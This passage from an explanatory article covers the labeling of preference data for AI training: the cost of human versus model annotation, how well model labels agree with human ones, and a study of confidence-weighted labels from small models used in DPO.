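Suppose the developer with 6,000 records decides to split a category that covers 5% of them. Reviewing those 300 records at four minutes each takes 20 hours, compared with 400 hours for the whole dataset. The developer should also check a sample of the other records, because the original annotators will have missed some cases. If a new rule concerns medical doses, for example, searching the rationales for "dose" or "overdose" will find many of the relevant records, but not those whose annotators didn't mention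 the dose.

Some labels become outdated even if the policy stays the same. HelpSteer3's form has a checkbox for answers that were out of date as of July 2024. An answer that was correct then may be wrong now, and a conversion table can't correct its label.

### Letting models fill in the fields

A language model can relabel an entire dataset for very little money. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labeled TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a model. After a policy change, a developer can rerun the model overnight with new instructions, and nobody has to reread the disturbing material.

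Models can also do part of an annotator's work. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people who started from machine-written draft labels annotated videos about 23% faster. For *MM-RLHF* (2025), a preference dataset with images and video, GPT-4o expanded people's annotations into fuller rationales. This saves annotators typing, but the added sentences may contain reasons the annotator never had.

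Models seem to do well on simple descriptive fields. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had models label each prompt's task type, and human checkers accepted 96.2% of the 500 labels they reviewed. The checkers saw the model's label before judging it, which makes agreement easier, and a task type such as coding is easier to recognize than a kind of harm.

Preferences are harder. The same team had models relabel pairs that people had already judged carefully, and measured how often the results matched. They separated pairs with a fairly objective answer from those that depend on taste:

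| Who labeled the pair | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| Same, with the models shown similar human-labeled pairs | 93% | 84% |

The comparison favors the combined methods because the people who made the original labels had also used AI tools. In a separate test, filtering new training data with human judgments improved a reward model by 2.3 points over the starting model, while filtering with models alone improved it by 0.1 points. These results date from 2025, and current models would probably do better alone.

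A budget also buys more labels if models guided by human labels do some of the labeling. At the prices Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume, $50,000 buys either 100,000 human labels at 50 cents each, or 50,000 human labels plus 500,000 model labels at 5 cents each.

In March 2026, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found that even a very small model can take over much of the labeling. They trained models with 125 million or about 500 million parameters on 30% of the human-labeled pairs in a dataset, then had them score the answers in the other 70%. The higher-scoring answer became the preferred one. If $g$ is the gap between the two scores, the pair's weight in the DPO loss was

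$$C = 2\sigma(g) - 1$$

A gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, and a gap of 0.2 gives only 0.10, so pairs for which the small model's prediction is uncertain have little effect on training. Keeping only the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps also worked well, but weighting worked better and required no cutoff.

They compared larger models trained on these weighted labels with models trained on all the human labels. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above that of its starting version:

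| Data | 1.3B model, human labels | 1.3B model, weighted labels | 7B model, human labels | 7B model, weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Anthropic, both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The weighted labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons. This is surprising because the small models agreed with the human labels only about 64% of the time on the combined Anthropic data. The models may have learned what annotators usually prefer and averaged out individual mistakes, and the weights may have limited the harm from doubtful pairs. The result also fits Wu's finding that wrong labels on close pairs are especially harmful, since this method gives those pairs little weight.

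The experiment still depended on human labels, because the small models learned from tens of thousands of them. Each figure comes from a single training run, and no people judged the answers. A reward model may favor the same typical features as the small model, so the result doesn't show that users would agree.

The method also gives the least weight to cases where a developer may most need human opinions. If people disagree about whether to answer a risky question, a small model trained on their choices will probably give a refusal and a helpful answer about the same score, so the method will give that pair little weight.

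Studies of agreement have a similar limit. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, on both easier and harder tasks, while crowdworkers agreed with those people less often. For many labels, a model may therefore be a better choice than inexpensive crowdworkers. But a model that matches the usual level of agreement may still disagree for different reasons than people do, or fail to represent groups whose views differ from the majority's. A model's rationale can describe the answers correctly, but it isn't evidence of why any person preferred one.

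OpenAI had a model grade the answers during GPT-5's safety training but still used people to compare the results. Wang and colleagues noted in May 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, although they had the strongest models.
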